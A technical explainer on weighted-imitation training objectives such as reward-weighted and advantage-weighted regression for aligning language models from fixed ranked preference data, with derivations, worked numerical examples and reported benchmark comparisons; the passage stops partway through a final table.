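# What weighted-imitation objectives optimize when aligning language models from fixed ranked data

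## From ranked responses to a training objective

Weighted imitation is a family of methods for training a language model on a fixed collection of ranked or scored responses. The model learns to reproduce the responses, as in ordinary supervised training, but better responses get larger weights. The approach comes from two reinforcement learning methods, reward-weighted regression (RWR) and advantage-weighted regression (AWR). The main alternative is direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one.

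Both families are shorter alternatives to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, as Lambert (2025) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers start from a model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences between responses, and train a separate reward model to predict those preferences. The language model then generates new responses throughout training, and the reward model scores them. With fixed data, people or other models produce and rank the responses once, and training never samples new ones. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, point out that this avoids the computation needed for sampling and turns alignment into a supervised learning problem. The weighted version of that problem is easy to write down, but it is harder to state what it optimizes.

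### Ranked data

Each entry in a ranked dataset holds a prompt, two or more responses, and an order from best to worst. The order may cover every response or only mark the best one. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) mentions that developers have used picking the best of a group, ranking a group, and choosing within a pair. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons. These comparisons are highly correlated, and Lambert recounts that simply shuffling them into the dataset made the reward model overfit, so the InstructGPT team kept each prompt's comparisons together and averaged them.

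The judge can also be a model. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled several responses to each of 120,000 prompts and scored them with a large reward model. They kept the top-scoring response as "chosen" and a random other one as "rejected", which discards the information in the remaining responses' scores. Rankings are also only relative, and Lambert notes that the chosen response need not be correct, since every response on the list may be wrong.

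A language model assigns a probability to every possible response by multiplying the probabilities of the response's successive tokens (words or pieces of words). In reinforcement learning, a distribution over actions, which here are responses, is called a policy. We write π(y) for the probability that the model in training gives to response y, omitting the prompt. The responses in the dataset came from the behaviour distribution μ, which may represent one model, a mixture of models, or human writers. The reference policy π_ref is the starting model, and alignment objectives are meant to keep π close to it.

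The reference policy matches the distribution that produced the data when developers sample the responses from the starting model, but public datasets often come from elsewhere. For that case, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, recommend first training a reference policy on the preferred responses. This narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because a policy trained only on preferred responses still differs from the distribution that produced both the preferred and the rejected ones.

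Take one prompt with four possible responses, A, B, C and D. In the data, 40 percent of the responses to this prompt are A, 30 percent are B, 25 percent are C and 5 percent are D. Judges tend to rank them in the opposite order, with D best and A worst. (Real responses are long and seldom repeat word for word, so the shares stand in for probabilities that nobody could count directly.)

### From an order to numbers

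A training loss needs numbers, and the usual way to get them is to fit a reward: a function r(y) that gives each response a score. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links scores to choices between two responses. It sets the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ at

P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. A lead of 1 in reward therefore means winning 73 percent of the time, and a lead of 3 means 95 percent. In practice the reward model is itself a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, and training adjusts it to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

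The Plackett–Luce model extends this to whole lists by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The judge first picks one response from the full list, each with probability proportional to exp(r), then picks from those remaining in the same way, and so on. Suppose the four responses A, B, C and D have rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3. The judge puts D first with probability 0.64, picks C from the remaining three with probability 0.67, and prefers B to A with probability 0.73. The full order D, C, B, A then has probability 0.31, the highest of the 24 possible orders. With two responses, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

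One can also split a ranking into pairs and fit a Bradley–Terry model to them. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved that the pairwise and full-list fits both converge on the true reward when that reward is linear and the judges follow Plackett–Luce. They also proved that the full-list fit is asymptotically more efficient. Full-list fits are still used. For example, *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a linear Plackett–Luce model to rankings, with each response's rubric embedding as its features.

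Here is the example with its rewards filled in:

| Response | Share of the data, μ | Reward, r | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0 | −0.95 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.25 | 2 | 1.05 |
| D | 0.05 | 3 | 2.05 |

The average reward in the data is 0.30 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.95. The advantage of a response is its reward minus a baseline, which here is this average, so a response with a positive advantage is better than the data's average response to the prompt. B's advantage is only 1 − 0.95 = 0.05.

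Rankings don't fully determine the fitted rewards, because adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes no preference probability. Rafailov and colleagues prove this for Plackett–Luce models in general. The constant matters later, when the rewards are used to compute weights. The InstructGPT team fixed it by convention, shifting the reward so that human-written demonstrations scored zero on average. Subtracting a per-prompt baseline removes the constant.

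Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model needs only to preserve the order of the true rewards, so any increasing transformation of them will do. Order is enough for picking the best of several responses, but a weight such as exp(r/β) also depends on the spacing of the scores, because doubling every reward keeps the order but squares every weight. Under Bradley–Terry, the spacing comes from how consistently judges choose one response over another, and unanimous judges give no finite spacing. Tang and colleagues observe that when the preferred and rejected responses are perfectly separable, the logistic loss keeps pushing the predicted gap towards infinity.

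If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no single score per response can reproduce the cycle. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) raises this limitation as an objection to the whole approach. Replacing the logistic loss with a squared loss still yields a usable score. Tang and colleagues show that, whatever the structure of the preferences, the squared loss recovers, up to a constant, the probability that a response beats a random draw from μ, but a response's score then depends on which other responses happened to be in the dataset.

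Another option is to skip the fitted reward and compute scores from rank alone. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) spaces scores evenly from 1 for the best response to −1 for the worst, which would give D, C, B and A the scores 1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1. These scores would stay the same even if judges could barely tell C from D, whereas a fitted reward would move the two closer together. Half of the scores are negative, so they would also need to be exponentiated or shifted to serve as imitation weights.

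One part of the loss in *CycleAlign* (2023) imitates only the top-ranked response, giving it a weight of one and every other response a weight of zero. *LiPO* (2024) instead compares responses in pairs and weights each pair according to how far apart the two responses are in quality and in rank. This worked better than weighting all pairs equally on a summarization dataset and a dialogue dataset, so the ranked list contained useful information beyond which response in each pair was better.

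### The regularized reward objective

The most direct way to train on a reward is to maximize its average over the policy's own responses, E_π[r(y)]. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this objective is flawed because the best policy under it always gives the single highest-scoring response, or splits its probability among responses tied for the top. This is true even if the reward is perfect and training explores every possible response.

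RLHF therefore adds a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution p lies from another, q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)).

It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are identical. Swapping p and q generally changes its value. The KL-regularized objective is

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

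where the temperature β > 0 sets the price of departing from π_ref.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in a few lines. Writing out the KL term and taking −β outside the sum gives

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log[ π(y) / (π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)) ].

The denominator looks almost like a probability distribution, but it does not sum to one. Let Z = Σ_y π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) be its sum, and define

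π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The denominator then equals Z·π*(y), and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π, so maximizing J is the same as minimizing KL(π‖π*), which reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π = π*. For any policy π, J(π) is below its maximum by β times this divergence.

The solution π* is a tilted target, meaning a base distribution (here π_ref) multiplied by exp(r/β) and renormalized. Any constant added to the rewards cancels in Z, so the undetermined constant in a fitted reward does not affect π*. Korbak and colleagues interpret π* as a Bayesian posterior, with π_ref as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. On their account, alignment has two steps, choosing a target distribution and then approximating it, and either can fail on its own, through a badly chosen reward or a poor fitting procedure.

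π* is hard to use even with the formula, because Z is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating Z takes a lot of computation. RLHF approaches π* by sampling from the policy and updating it. DPO instead solves the formula for r, so Z cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt.

### Two directions of divergence

RLHF minimizes the reverse KL divergence, KL(policy‖target), which averages over the policy's responses and so is large when the policy often produces responses that are unlikely under the target. Forward KL, KL(target‖policy), averages over the target's responses, so it is large when the policy rarely produces responses that are likely under the target.

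Suppose the target splits evenly between two responses and the policy gives one of them 99 percent and the other 1 percent. The forward KL is 1.61 and the reverse KL is 0.64 (in natural logarithms). If the less likely response falls to one in a million, forward KL rises to 6.2, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Reverse KL rises only slightly and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. For this reason textbooks describe forward KL as mode-covering and reverse KL as mode-seeking, where a mode is a region of high probability under the target.

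If the policy can represent the target exactly, both directions of the divergence reach zero at the same solution. The direction matters when the policy cannot represent the target exactly or when training ends early. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) treats both directions as ways to fit an exponentially weighted behaviour policy, and cautions that they may perform differently in practice even with highly expressive models.

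The two directions of KL also require different data. Estimating reverse KL by sampling requires responses from the current policy, which fixed data does not supply. Forward KL requires responses from the target. Ordinary supervised training is the simplest case, since it minimizes forward KL from the data distribution to the policy. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies a model that already represents an old behaviour and a new one correctly and has only to learn how often to use each. If the training data contain only the new behaviour, the forward-KL optimum gives the old one zero probability. If a fraction λ of the data is replaced with old examples, the optimum gives the old behaviour probability λ.

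### The weighted-imitation loss

Weighted imitation changes that mixture by means of weights. Its general loss is

L(π) = −E_μ[w(y) log π(y)],

where w(y) ≥ 0 is a weight that rises with a response's reward or rank. On an actual dataset, the expectation becomes an average over the stored responses. Computing log π(y) means adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens in y, exactly as in supervised fine-tuning, and setting w(y) = 1 everywhere gives back supervised fine-tuning itself.

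With unlimited data, the average over the dataset equals the expectation under μ. With unlimited capacity, π can be any distribution. To find the minimizer under these conditions, let Z_w = Σ_y μ(y)w(y) be the average weight, assume that it is positive and finite, and define q(y) = μ(y)w(y)/Z_w. Since μ(y)w(y) = Z_w·q(y), the loss is

L(π) = −Z_w Σ_y q(y) log π(y) = Z_w·[H(q) + KL(q‖π)],

where H(q) = −Σ_y q(y) log q(y) is the entropy of q. The last step is the standard split of a cross-entropy into an entropy and a forward KL, which Lambert uses to explain distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Neither Z_w nor H(q) depends on π, so the minimizer is

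π(y) = μ(y)w(y)/Z_w.

The base distribution in this result is μ, the source of the data. The reference policy π_ref does not appear, even if training starts from π_ref. Multiplying all the weights by a constant does not change the minimizer, because dividing by Z_w cancels the constant.

Across many prompts the cancellation is only partial, because each prompt has its own Z_w, which multiplies that prompt's share of the total loss. A model with unlimited capacity can still fit every prompt perfectly, but a real model can't, and it will fit those with large average weights more closely. With exponential weights, the arbitrary constant in a fitted reward therefore affects the result. Adding c to every reward for one prompt multiplies all of that prompt's weights by exp(c/β), which changes how much the prompt counts even though its ranking is the same. Using advantages instead of raw rewards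 removes this effect, though prompts whose rewards are more widely spread can still have larger average weights.

The minimizer formula holds for every non-negative weight, so it does not determine whether training with a particular weight raises expected reward, approaches π*, or does something else when data and capacity are limited.

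## Weighted imitation as a lower bound on expected reward

The oldest account of what weighted imitation optimizes comes from statistics and robotics, and predates large language models. It uses the reward itself as the weight, w(y) = r(y), and needs no temperature or reference policy. If no reward is negative, minimizing the weighted loss maximizes a lower bound on E_π[r(y)], the average reward of the policy's own responses.

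### From expectation-maximization to reward-weighted regression

Expectation-maximization (EM), which Dempster, Laird and Rubin described in 1977, fits a model when some variables are unobserved. It computes how likely each value of the unobserved variables is under the current model, refits the model using those probabilities, and repeats. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) used EM to analyse a reinforcement learning rule that Hinton had proposed in 1989. They showed that in some circumstances the rule is certain to increase the average reward even when an update changes the parameters a great deal, whereas gradient ascent guarantees an increase only for small steps.

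The connection comes from treating rewards as probabilities. Suppose each response succeeds with probability proportional to its reward, and an observer learns that a response succeeded but not which one. Under a policy π, the unobserved response is y with probability π(y)r(y)/E_π[r]. Refitting the policy to this distribution by maximum likelihood means imitating the policy's own responses, weighted by their rewards. The rewards must be nonnegative because they are proportional to probabilities.

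Peters and Schaal generalized this framework in *Reinforcement learning by reward-weighted regression for operational space control* (2007) and used it to turn robot control problems with immediate rewards into weighted regressions. According to the history in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021), Kober and Peters, among others, later extended the method from single actions to whole episodes. Ranked responses fit the single-action setting, since a whole response can count as one action with one reward.

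### The bound and its gap

The bound rests on the inequality x ≥ 1 + log x, which holds for every positive x and is an equality only at x = 1. To apply it, first write the policy's average reward as an average over the data. This multiplies each reward by the ratio π(y)/μ(y), called an importance weight:

E_π[r(y)] = E_μ[(π(y)/μ(y))·r(y)] ≥ E_μ[r(y)·(1 + log(π(y)/μ(y)))].

The equality assumes that μ can produce everything π can. If it can't, the bound still holds, because the missing responses have nonnegative rewards and can only add to the left side. The only term on the right side that depends on π is E_μ[r(y) log π(y)], the weighted-imitation loss with its sign reversed.

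Let x = π(y)/μ(y). The gap between the two sides of the bound is then E_μ[r(y)·(x − 1 − log x)]. It is zero only when π and μ agree on every response with a positive reward. The gap widens as π(y) rises above or falls below μ(y) for any such response, and it becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to a positive-reward response in the data.

In the example with responses A to D, the products μ(y)r(y) are 0, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.15, which sum to 0.95. Dividing by the sum gives the policy that maximizes the bound:

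| Policy | A | B | C | D | Average reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data, μ | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Reward-weighted target | 0 | 0.316 | 0.526 | 0.158 | 1.84 | 1.51 |
| Nearly always D | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 2.94 | −1.24 |

Weighted imitation nearly doubles the average reward, but the best possible average is 3. A policy that almost always gives D comes close to 3, yet its lower bound is far below that of the untrained data distribution. The bound is so loose for this policy that maximizing the bound leads away from the best policy.

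The bound still guarantees some improvement. Let q be the reward-weighted target, μ(y)r(y)/E_μ[r]. Substituting it into the bound gives

E_π[r] ≥ E_μ[r]·(1 + KL(q‖μ) − KL(q‖π)).

Any policy closer to q than μ is, in forward KL, therefore has a higher average reward than the data. A model can thus improve on the data without reaching q exactly, even if it can't represent q or stops training early. Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux (2020) prove a version of this result for problems with many steps in *An operator view of policy gradient methods*.

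However, the guarantee compares the trained policy with μ, not with the policy at the start of training. If training started from the policy in the last row of the table, it would lower the average reward from 2.94 to 1.84 while the loss steadily improved. This could happen when a strong model trains on responses that a weaker one wrote.

### Repeating the step

RWR was originally an iterative method. After each fit, the new policy generates fresh responses, which receive rewards and become the data for the next fit. Ghosh and colleagues divide each round into an improvement step, which multiplies the policy by the reward and renormalizes, and a projection step, which finds the closest policy that the model can represent. They show that the improvement step multiplies the average reward by

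1 + Var_π(r)/(E_π[r])²,

where Var_π(r) is the variance of the reward under the current policy. In the example, the variance is 0.8475 and the gain is 0.8475/0.95 = 0.89. A policy that almost always gives the same response has almost no variance in its reward, so it hardly improves, even if that response is poor.

If each fit is exact, the policy after n rounds is proportional to μ(y)r(y)ⁿ. The average reward in the example rises to 2.09 after two rounds and 2.29 after three. After ten rounds it is 2.92, and the policy chooses D 92 percent of the time.

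Štrupl and colleagues proved that the procedure converges to an optimal policy if rewards are strictly positive, the starting policy gives every action some probability, expected returns are known exactly, and the policy can take any form. A's reward of 0 is not strictly positive, but this doesn't matter here because A is the worst response. With finitely many states and actions, the remaining error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. They also ran the exact update in a small gridworld, where it converged smoothly from random starting policies. Their proof doesn't cover neural networks, for which they expect convergence to a local optimum at best. They left learning from old data to future work.

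Fixed data allows only the first round. More passes over the same weighted responses bring the policy closer to q, but they don't change q. The second round would need responses from the new policy, some of which may not be in the dataset. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) similarly argues that training a language model only on positively weighted responses keeps the policy near μ, which limits how much it can improve before it has to generate new responses.

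Ghosh and colleagues observe that one round of training improves on whichever policy produced the data, so better data gives a better result, and the ideal data would come from the optimal policy.

### The position of zero

Adding 10 to every reward in the example changes the weights from 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 10, 11, 12 and 13. The target shares become 0.365, 0.301, 0.274 and 0.059, almost the same as in the data. The target's average reward is only 1.03 on the original scale. The variance of the reward is still 0.8475, but the gain is now 0.8475/10.95, or 0.08.

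This is because adding a constant c to the rewards adds c·E_μ[log π(y)] to the objective, which is ordinary unweighted imitation of the data. Up to a term that doesn't depend on π, this equals −c·KL(μ‖π), a penalty for moving π away from μ. Ghosh and colleagues credit this observation to Le Roux (2016) and note that the penalty may slow convergence. In the example, D's share passes 92 percent after 51 rounds instead of ten.

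With fixed data, there are no later rounds to make up for the slow start. A reward fitted to rankings has an arbitrary additive constant, so the rankings alone don't determine the result of linear weighting. One convention is to set the lowest reward to zero, which gives the strongest selection possible with linear weights that aren't negative. Setting zero higher makes some weights negative, which reverses the inequality behind the bound for those responses. Exponential weights avoid the problem within each prompt.

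### Reward-weighted fine-tuning of language models

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply these ideas to language models. In *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) use the original bound for conversations where a model answers a question over three turns. Their method, ReFit, weights the log-probability of everything the model wrote by the reward for the whole conversation. They expect the bound to be loose in practice because the ratio π/μ can be large.

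A variant called SWiFt subtracts the prompt's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards. Below-average conversations then get negative weights, so the objective is no longer a lower bound on expected reward. The motivation is that rewards between 9 and 10 produce much larger gradients than the same rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1.

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six datasets, with 500 tasks for each. GPT-4o graded the conversations to provide the reward, and all the methods trained on the same sampled conversations. Each dataset had two versions, one of which asked the model to write out its reasoning. These are the accuracies on ARC, a set of science questions:

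| Method | With written reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.377 | 0.565 |
| DPO on final responses | 0.647 | 0.638 |
| DPO on individual turns | 0.640 | 0.628 |
| Imitation of the highest-reward conversations | 0.699 | 0.797 |
| ReFit | 0.789 | 0.773 |
| SWiFt | 0.799 | 0.778 |

SWiFt had the highest accuracy in seven of the 12 comparisons. Some of its lead over DPO may come from formatting. When prompted for reasoning on ARC, the DPO model produced it in the requested format only 8.7 percent of the time, compared with 97.9 percent for SWiFt. But SWiFt was also well ahead of DPO in the version without reasoning. ReFit did not always beat DPO; on MathDial, a mathematics tutoring dataset, it scored 0.087 to DPO's 0.147.

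ReFit did nearly as well as SWiFt on most datasets. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest this is because their optimizer adapts to the size of the gradients. That can correct for a factor shared by all the weights, but not for a constant added to all of them. If rewards lie between 9 and 10, for example, the best response gets at most 11 percent more weight than the worst, regardless of the optimizer.

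They also argue that imitating only the best conversations wastes information, because it reduces the reward to a yes-or-no threshold. The ARC results without reasoning don't show any harm from this, and the numerical example shows why there need not be any. Keeping only C and D, with equal weights, gives them probabilities of 0.833 and 0.167 and an average reward of 2.17. Linear weights use all the reward information but reach only 1.84, because they still put almost a third of the policy's probability on B.

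### Tightening the bound with importance weights

Qin and Springenberg (2025) point out in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on filtered data is RWR with a reward of 1 for responses that pass the filter and 0 for the rest. It therefore maximizes a lower bound on the probability of success. With several quality thresholds, a response enters the training set once for each threshold it passes. Thresholds at 0, 1 and 2 would include A, B, C and D zero, one, two and three times respectively, which reproduces the linear weights.

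A two-lever example shows how much reward can be lost by optimizing the loose bound. One lever gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the other always does. The data comes from pulling each lever equally often and keeping only the successes, so two thirds of the remaining pulls are of the better lever. SFT copies that proportion and gets an average reward of 5/6, while always pulling the better lever would get 1.

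Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by introducing an auxiliary distribution s and applying the same inequality to π/s instead of π/μ. The weight on each response becomes (s(y)/μ(y))·r(y), and the bound is exact where π = s. During training, s follows the policy with a delay. In the lever example, this method, called importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT), trains the policy to pull the better lever every time. In effect, it imitates the later rounds of RWR by reweighting the original data.

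Reweighting the original data to imitate later rounds increases variance, as the example with four responses shows. Imitating the tenth round would require weights of r(y)¹⁰, so D would weigh 3¹⁰ = 59,049 and B would weigh 1. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted responses that would be as informative, would fall from 52 percent of the dataset in the first round to about 6 percent in the tenth. Fresh sampling avoids this collapse because good responses become more common in each new batch, while reweighting can use only the few in the original data.

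Qin and Springenberg therefore clip or smooth the weights. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct this way on 1,000 selected reasoning traces and compared the result with ordinary SFT on the same data. Their model scored 66.7 percent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 56.7 percent for SFT, a difference of three problems out of 30. It scored 64.1 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 60.6 percent for SFT. On the MATH 500 benchmark the two were nearly equal, at 94.8 and 94.4 percent.

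The traces came from a Gemini model whose probabilities were not available, so the experiment used the starting model in place of μ in the weights. The derivation requires the real μ, so the lower bound is not guaranteed with this substitute. The experiment also treated all the traces as equally good, so it tested the importance weights but not the use of rankings.

Their robotics experiments did use graded data. On a simulated kitchen task, fine-tuning on filtered data scored 45.6, adding quality weights raised the score to 58.2, and adding importance weights raised it to 61.8. Standard deviations over three runs were between 4 and 8.5, so only the overall improvement is clear. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) later used iw-SFT as a baseline and found that its own method, which also limits how far the policy moves, performed better in the end.

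### Dynamic and anchored fine-tuning

Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) uses a simpler weight, the probability π(y) that the model currently gives the response. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, derive it by rewriting the SFT gradient as if the model had generated the data. In that form, SFT rewards an exact match with the reference response and divides the reward by π(y), so unlikely responses produce very large updates. Multiplying by π(y) cancels the division. *GFT* (2026) gives the same interpretation of SFT and likewise attributes high variance to it.

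The weight contains no reward, and a short calculation shows what it optimizes. DFT treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient, which gives

E_μ[π(y)∇log π(y)] = Σ_y μ(y)∇π(y) = ∇E_π[μ(y)].

This is the gradient of an average reward in which each response's reward is its frequency in the data. DFT therefore maximizes the probability of the reference response when each prompt has a single correct one, and favours the most common response when a prompt has several. Applying DFT to all four responses in the example would move the policy towards A, the worst, so the data has to be filtered or weighted by reward first.

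In practice, Wu and colleagues apply the weight to each token separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 worked mathematics problems and averaged its accuracy over five benchmarks. The starting model scored 15.92, SFT 18.01 and DFT 31.58. When they instead used the probability of the whole response as the weight, as in the derivation, the score was only 15.75, because those probabilities are so small that the loss provides almost no training signal. The gain depends on weighting tokens separately, so the argument about whole responses doesn't explain it.

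Wu and colleagues also tested DFT on the model's own responses, sampling four for each of 100,000 problems and keeping the correct ones. DFT scored 35.43, ordinary imitation of the same correct responses 23.97, and DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect responses 23.20. But on Natural Questions, a dataset of factual questions, SFT raised accuracy from 31.24 to 36.62 percent, while DFT lowered it to 30.14. They explain that DFT reinforces answers the model already gives high probability, so the model learns little from facts it gives low probability.

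*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) also treats SFT as a policy gradient but arrives at nearly the opposite weight. It identifies the missing baseline as the problem and subtracts the model's current probability of success from a reward of 1, which gives the most weight to the examples the model is least likely to get right. The policy-gradient view of SFT therefore doesn't determine which examples should get more weight.

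*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su et al., 2025) places DFT within the RWR account and proves that it corresponds to an auxiliary distribution that gives a tighter bound than SFT's whenever the model assigns different probabilities to different training responses. But nothing in DFT keeps the policy near its starting point. Responses that are already likely get more weight and become even more likely, until training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data. The bound then loosens and the effective sample size falls.

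Their remedy, anchored supervised fine-tuning (ASFT), adds λ·KL(π_ref‖π) to the DFT loss, with λ = 0.05. This is the same kind of penalty that a constant added to the rewards creates, except that it pulls the policy towards the starting model instead of the data. They tested it on medical questions with LLaMA-2-7B and on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, and report average accuracy over several benchmarks:

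| Method | Medical, 10,000 examples | Medical, 100,000 | Mathematics, 30,000 | Mathematics, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.38 | 31.38 | 12.61 | 12.61 |
| SFT | 33.37 | 35.71 | 19.93 | 19.15 |
| SFT with the KL penalty | 30.95 | 31.85 | 18.60 | 19.22 |
| DFT | 29.19 | 38.06 | 27.66 | 26.04 |
| ASFT | 42.03 | 39.98 | 27.18 | 30.50 |

With 10,000 medical examples, DFT made the model worse than it was before training, and adding a KL penalty to SFT made SFT worse, but DFT with the KL penalty gained more than ten points. The penalty helped DFT much less with 100,000 medical examples, and with 30,000 mathematics examples DFT did slightly better without it.

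## Weighted imitation as a projection onto a reward-tilted distribution

Weighted imitation can also weight each response by exp(r(y)/β) instead of by the reward itself. These exponential weights define a target distribution that balances reward against distance from the data, and training fits the model to this target by minimizing forward KL.

### Deriving advantage-weighted regression

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) give the standard derivation in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*. They developed the method, AWR, for simulated robots and animated characters, where a policy chooses an action in each state. For ranked responses, the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action.

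The derivation starts from the policy's improvement over the data, E_π[r(y)] − E_μ[r(y)]. Since the advantage is A(y) = r(y) − E_μ[r], this improvement equals E_π[A(y)]. AWR maximizes it while limiting how far the policy can move from the data:

maximize E_π[A(y)] subject to KL(π‖μ) ≤ ε.

In control problems, a policy's actions affect which states it reaches. Peng and colleagues evaluate the new policy on the states that μ reached, which is accurate only while the two policies are similar, so they limit how far the new policy can move from μ. The prompts in a ranked dataset don't depend on the policy, so this approximation introduces no error here. A limit is still sensible, because rewards fitted to the data may be unreliable for responses very different from those in the data.

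Lagrange multipliers turn the constrained problem into an unconstrained one by putting a price on each constraint. Here β is the price of distance, and α makes the probabilities sum to one:

L = Σ_y π(y)A(y) + β(ε − Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/μ(y))) + α(1 − Σ_y π(y)).

Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

A(y) − β log π(y) + β log μ(y) − β − α = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives μ(y)·exp(A(y)/β) times a factor that is the same for every response. Because the probabilities sum to one, that factor must be 1/Z:

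π*(y) = μ(y)·exp(A(y)/β)/Z, where Z = Σ_y μ(y)·exp(A(y)/β).

A real model may be unable to represent π* exactly. Peng and colleagues therefore project π* onto the set of policies that the model can represent, which means finding the one with the smallest forward KL:

KL(π*‖π) = constant − (1/Z)·E_μ[exp(A(y)/β) log π(y)].

Removing the constant and the factor 1/Z leaves the AWR loss, −E_μ[exp(A(y)/β) log π(y)]. This is the weighted-imitation loss with w(y) = exp(A(y)/β).

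For the four responses, β = 1 gives these values:

| Response | Data, μ | Advantage, A | Weight, exp(A) | μ·exp(A) | Target, π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | −0.95 | 0.387 | 0.155 | 0.098 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.051 | 0.315 | 0.201 |
| C | 0.25 | 1.05 | 2.858 | 0.714 | 0.454 |
| D | 0.05 | 2.05 | 7.768 | 0.388 | 0.247 |

The fifth column sums to Z = 1.57. The average reward rises from 0.95 to 1.85, and KL(π*‖μ) is 0.45, so β = 1 corresponds to a limit of ε = 0.45. Linear weights reached almost the same average reward, 1.84, but their target has a KL divergence of 0.59 from μ. The exponential target has the lowest KL divergence from μ of any distribution with an average reward of 1.85.

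Earlier methods adjusted β during training to keep the distance within a chosen limit. Peng and colleagues found that a fixed β also works, so in practice developers choose β, which then determines the distance. Because the limit applies to the average distance over all states, the same β can be used for every prompt.

They also tested AWR on fixed datasets of a million timesteps for each of several simulated movement tasks. The resulting policies performed as well as or better than the ones that had produced the data.

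### Related methods

Relative entropy policy search (REPS; Peters, Mülling and Altün, 2010) tilts the joint distribution over states and actions, so it accounts for the policy's influence on which states occur. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) gives the solution as the old joint distribution multiplied by exp(ηA) and renormalized, where η corresponds to 1/β. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (MPO; Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) keeps the distribution of states fixed and tilts the current policy instead of the data distribution. It recomputes the temperature from ε in each round, and for a language model it would have to generate new responses. *AWAC* (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tilts the data distribution but compares each action with the current policy, using a learned estimate of long-term reward called a critic. *Critic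 Regularized Regression* (Wang, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) uses either the same exponential weights or a filter that keeps an action only if its advantage over the current policy is positive.

For a single response with a known reward, using the current policy's average reward as the baseline instead of the data's only subtracts a different constant. AWR, AWAC and the exponential version of critic-regularized regression therefore have the same target. The filter behaves differently because its threshold rises as the policy improves. In the example, the filter first removes A, which raises the policy's average reward to 1.58. It then removes B, which raises the average to 2.17, and finally C. If each fit is exact, the policy ends up always giving D, even though the data never changes.

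Wang and colleagues also show that exponential weights can favour the worse option when rewards are noisy. Suppose one lever pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, another always pays 0.9, and two thirds of the recorded pulls are of the first lever. Weighting each pull by its own payoff favours the first lever at every temperature, and the better lever's share never exceeds 42 percent. Weighting by each lever's average payoff instead favours the better lever when the temperature is low enough. A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so this problem arises mainly when the weights come directly from individual judgements.

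### The data distribution as the anchor

AWR's target has the same form as the RLHF optimum, but its base distribution is μ instead of π_ref. If other models wrote the responses, training pulls the policy towards the way those models write, including stylistic habits that the reward doesn't measure. At a very high temperature, exponential weighting becomes ordinary imitation of the data, as Wang and colleagues note, whereas RLHF leaves the starting model unchanged.

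Suppose that the starting model in the example is already better than the models that wrote the data. With β = 1 and perfectly accurate rewards, the two targets are:

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
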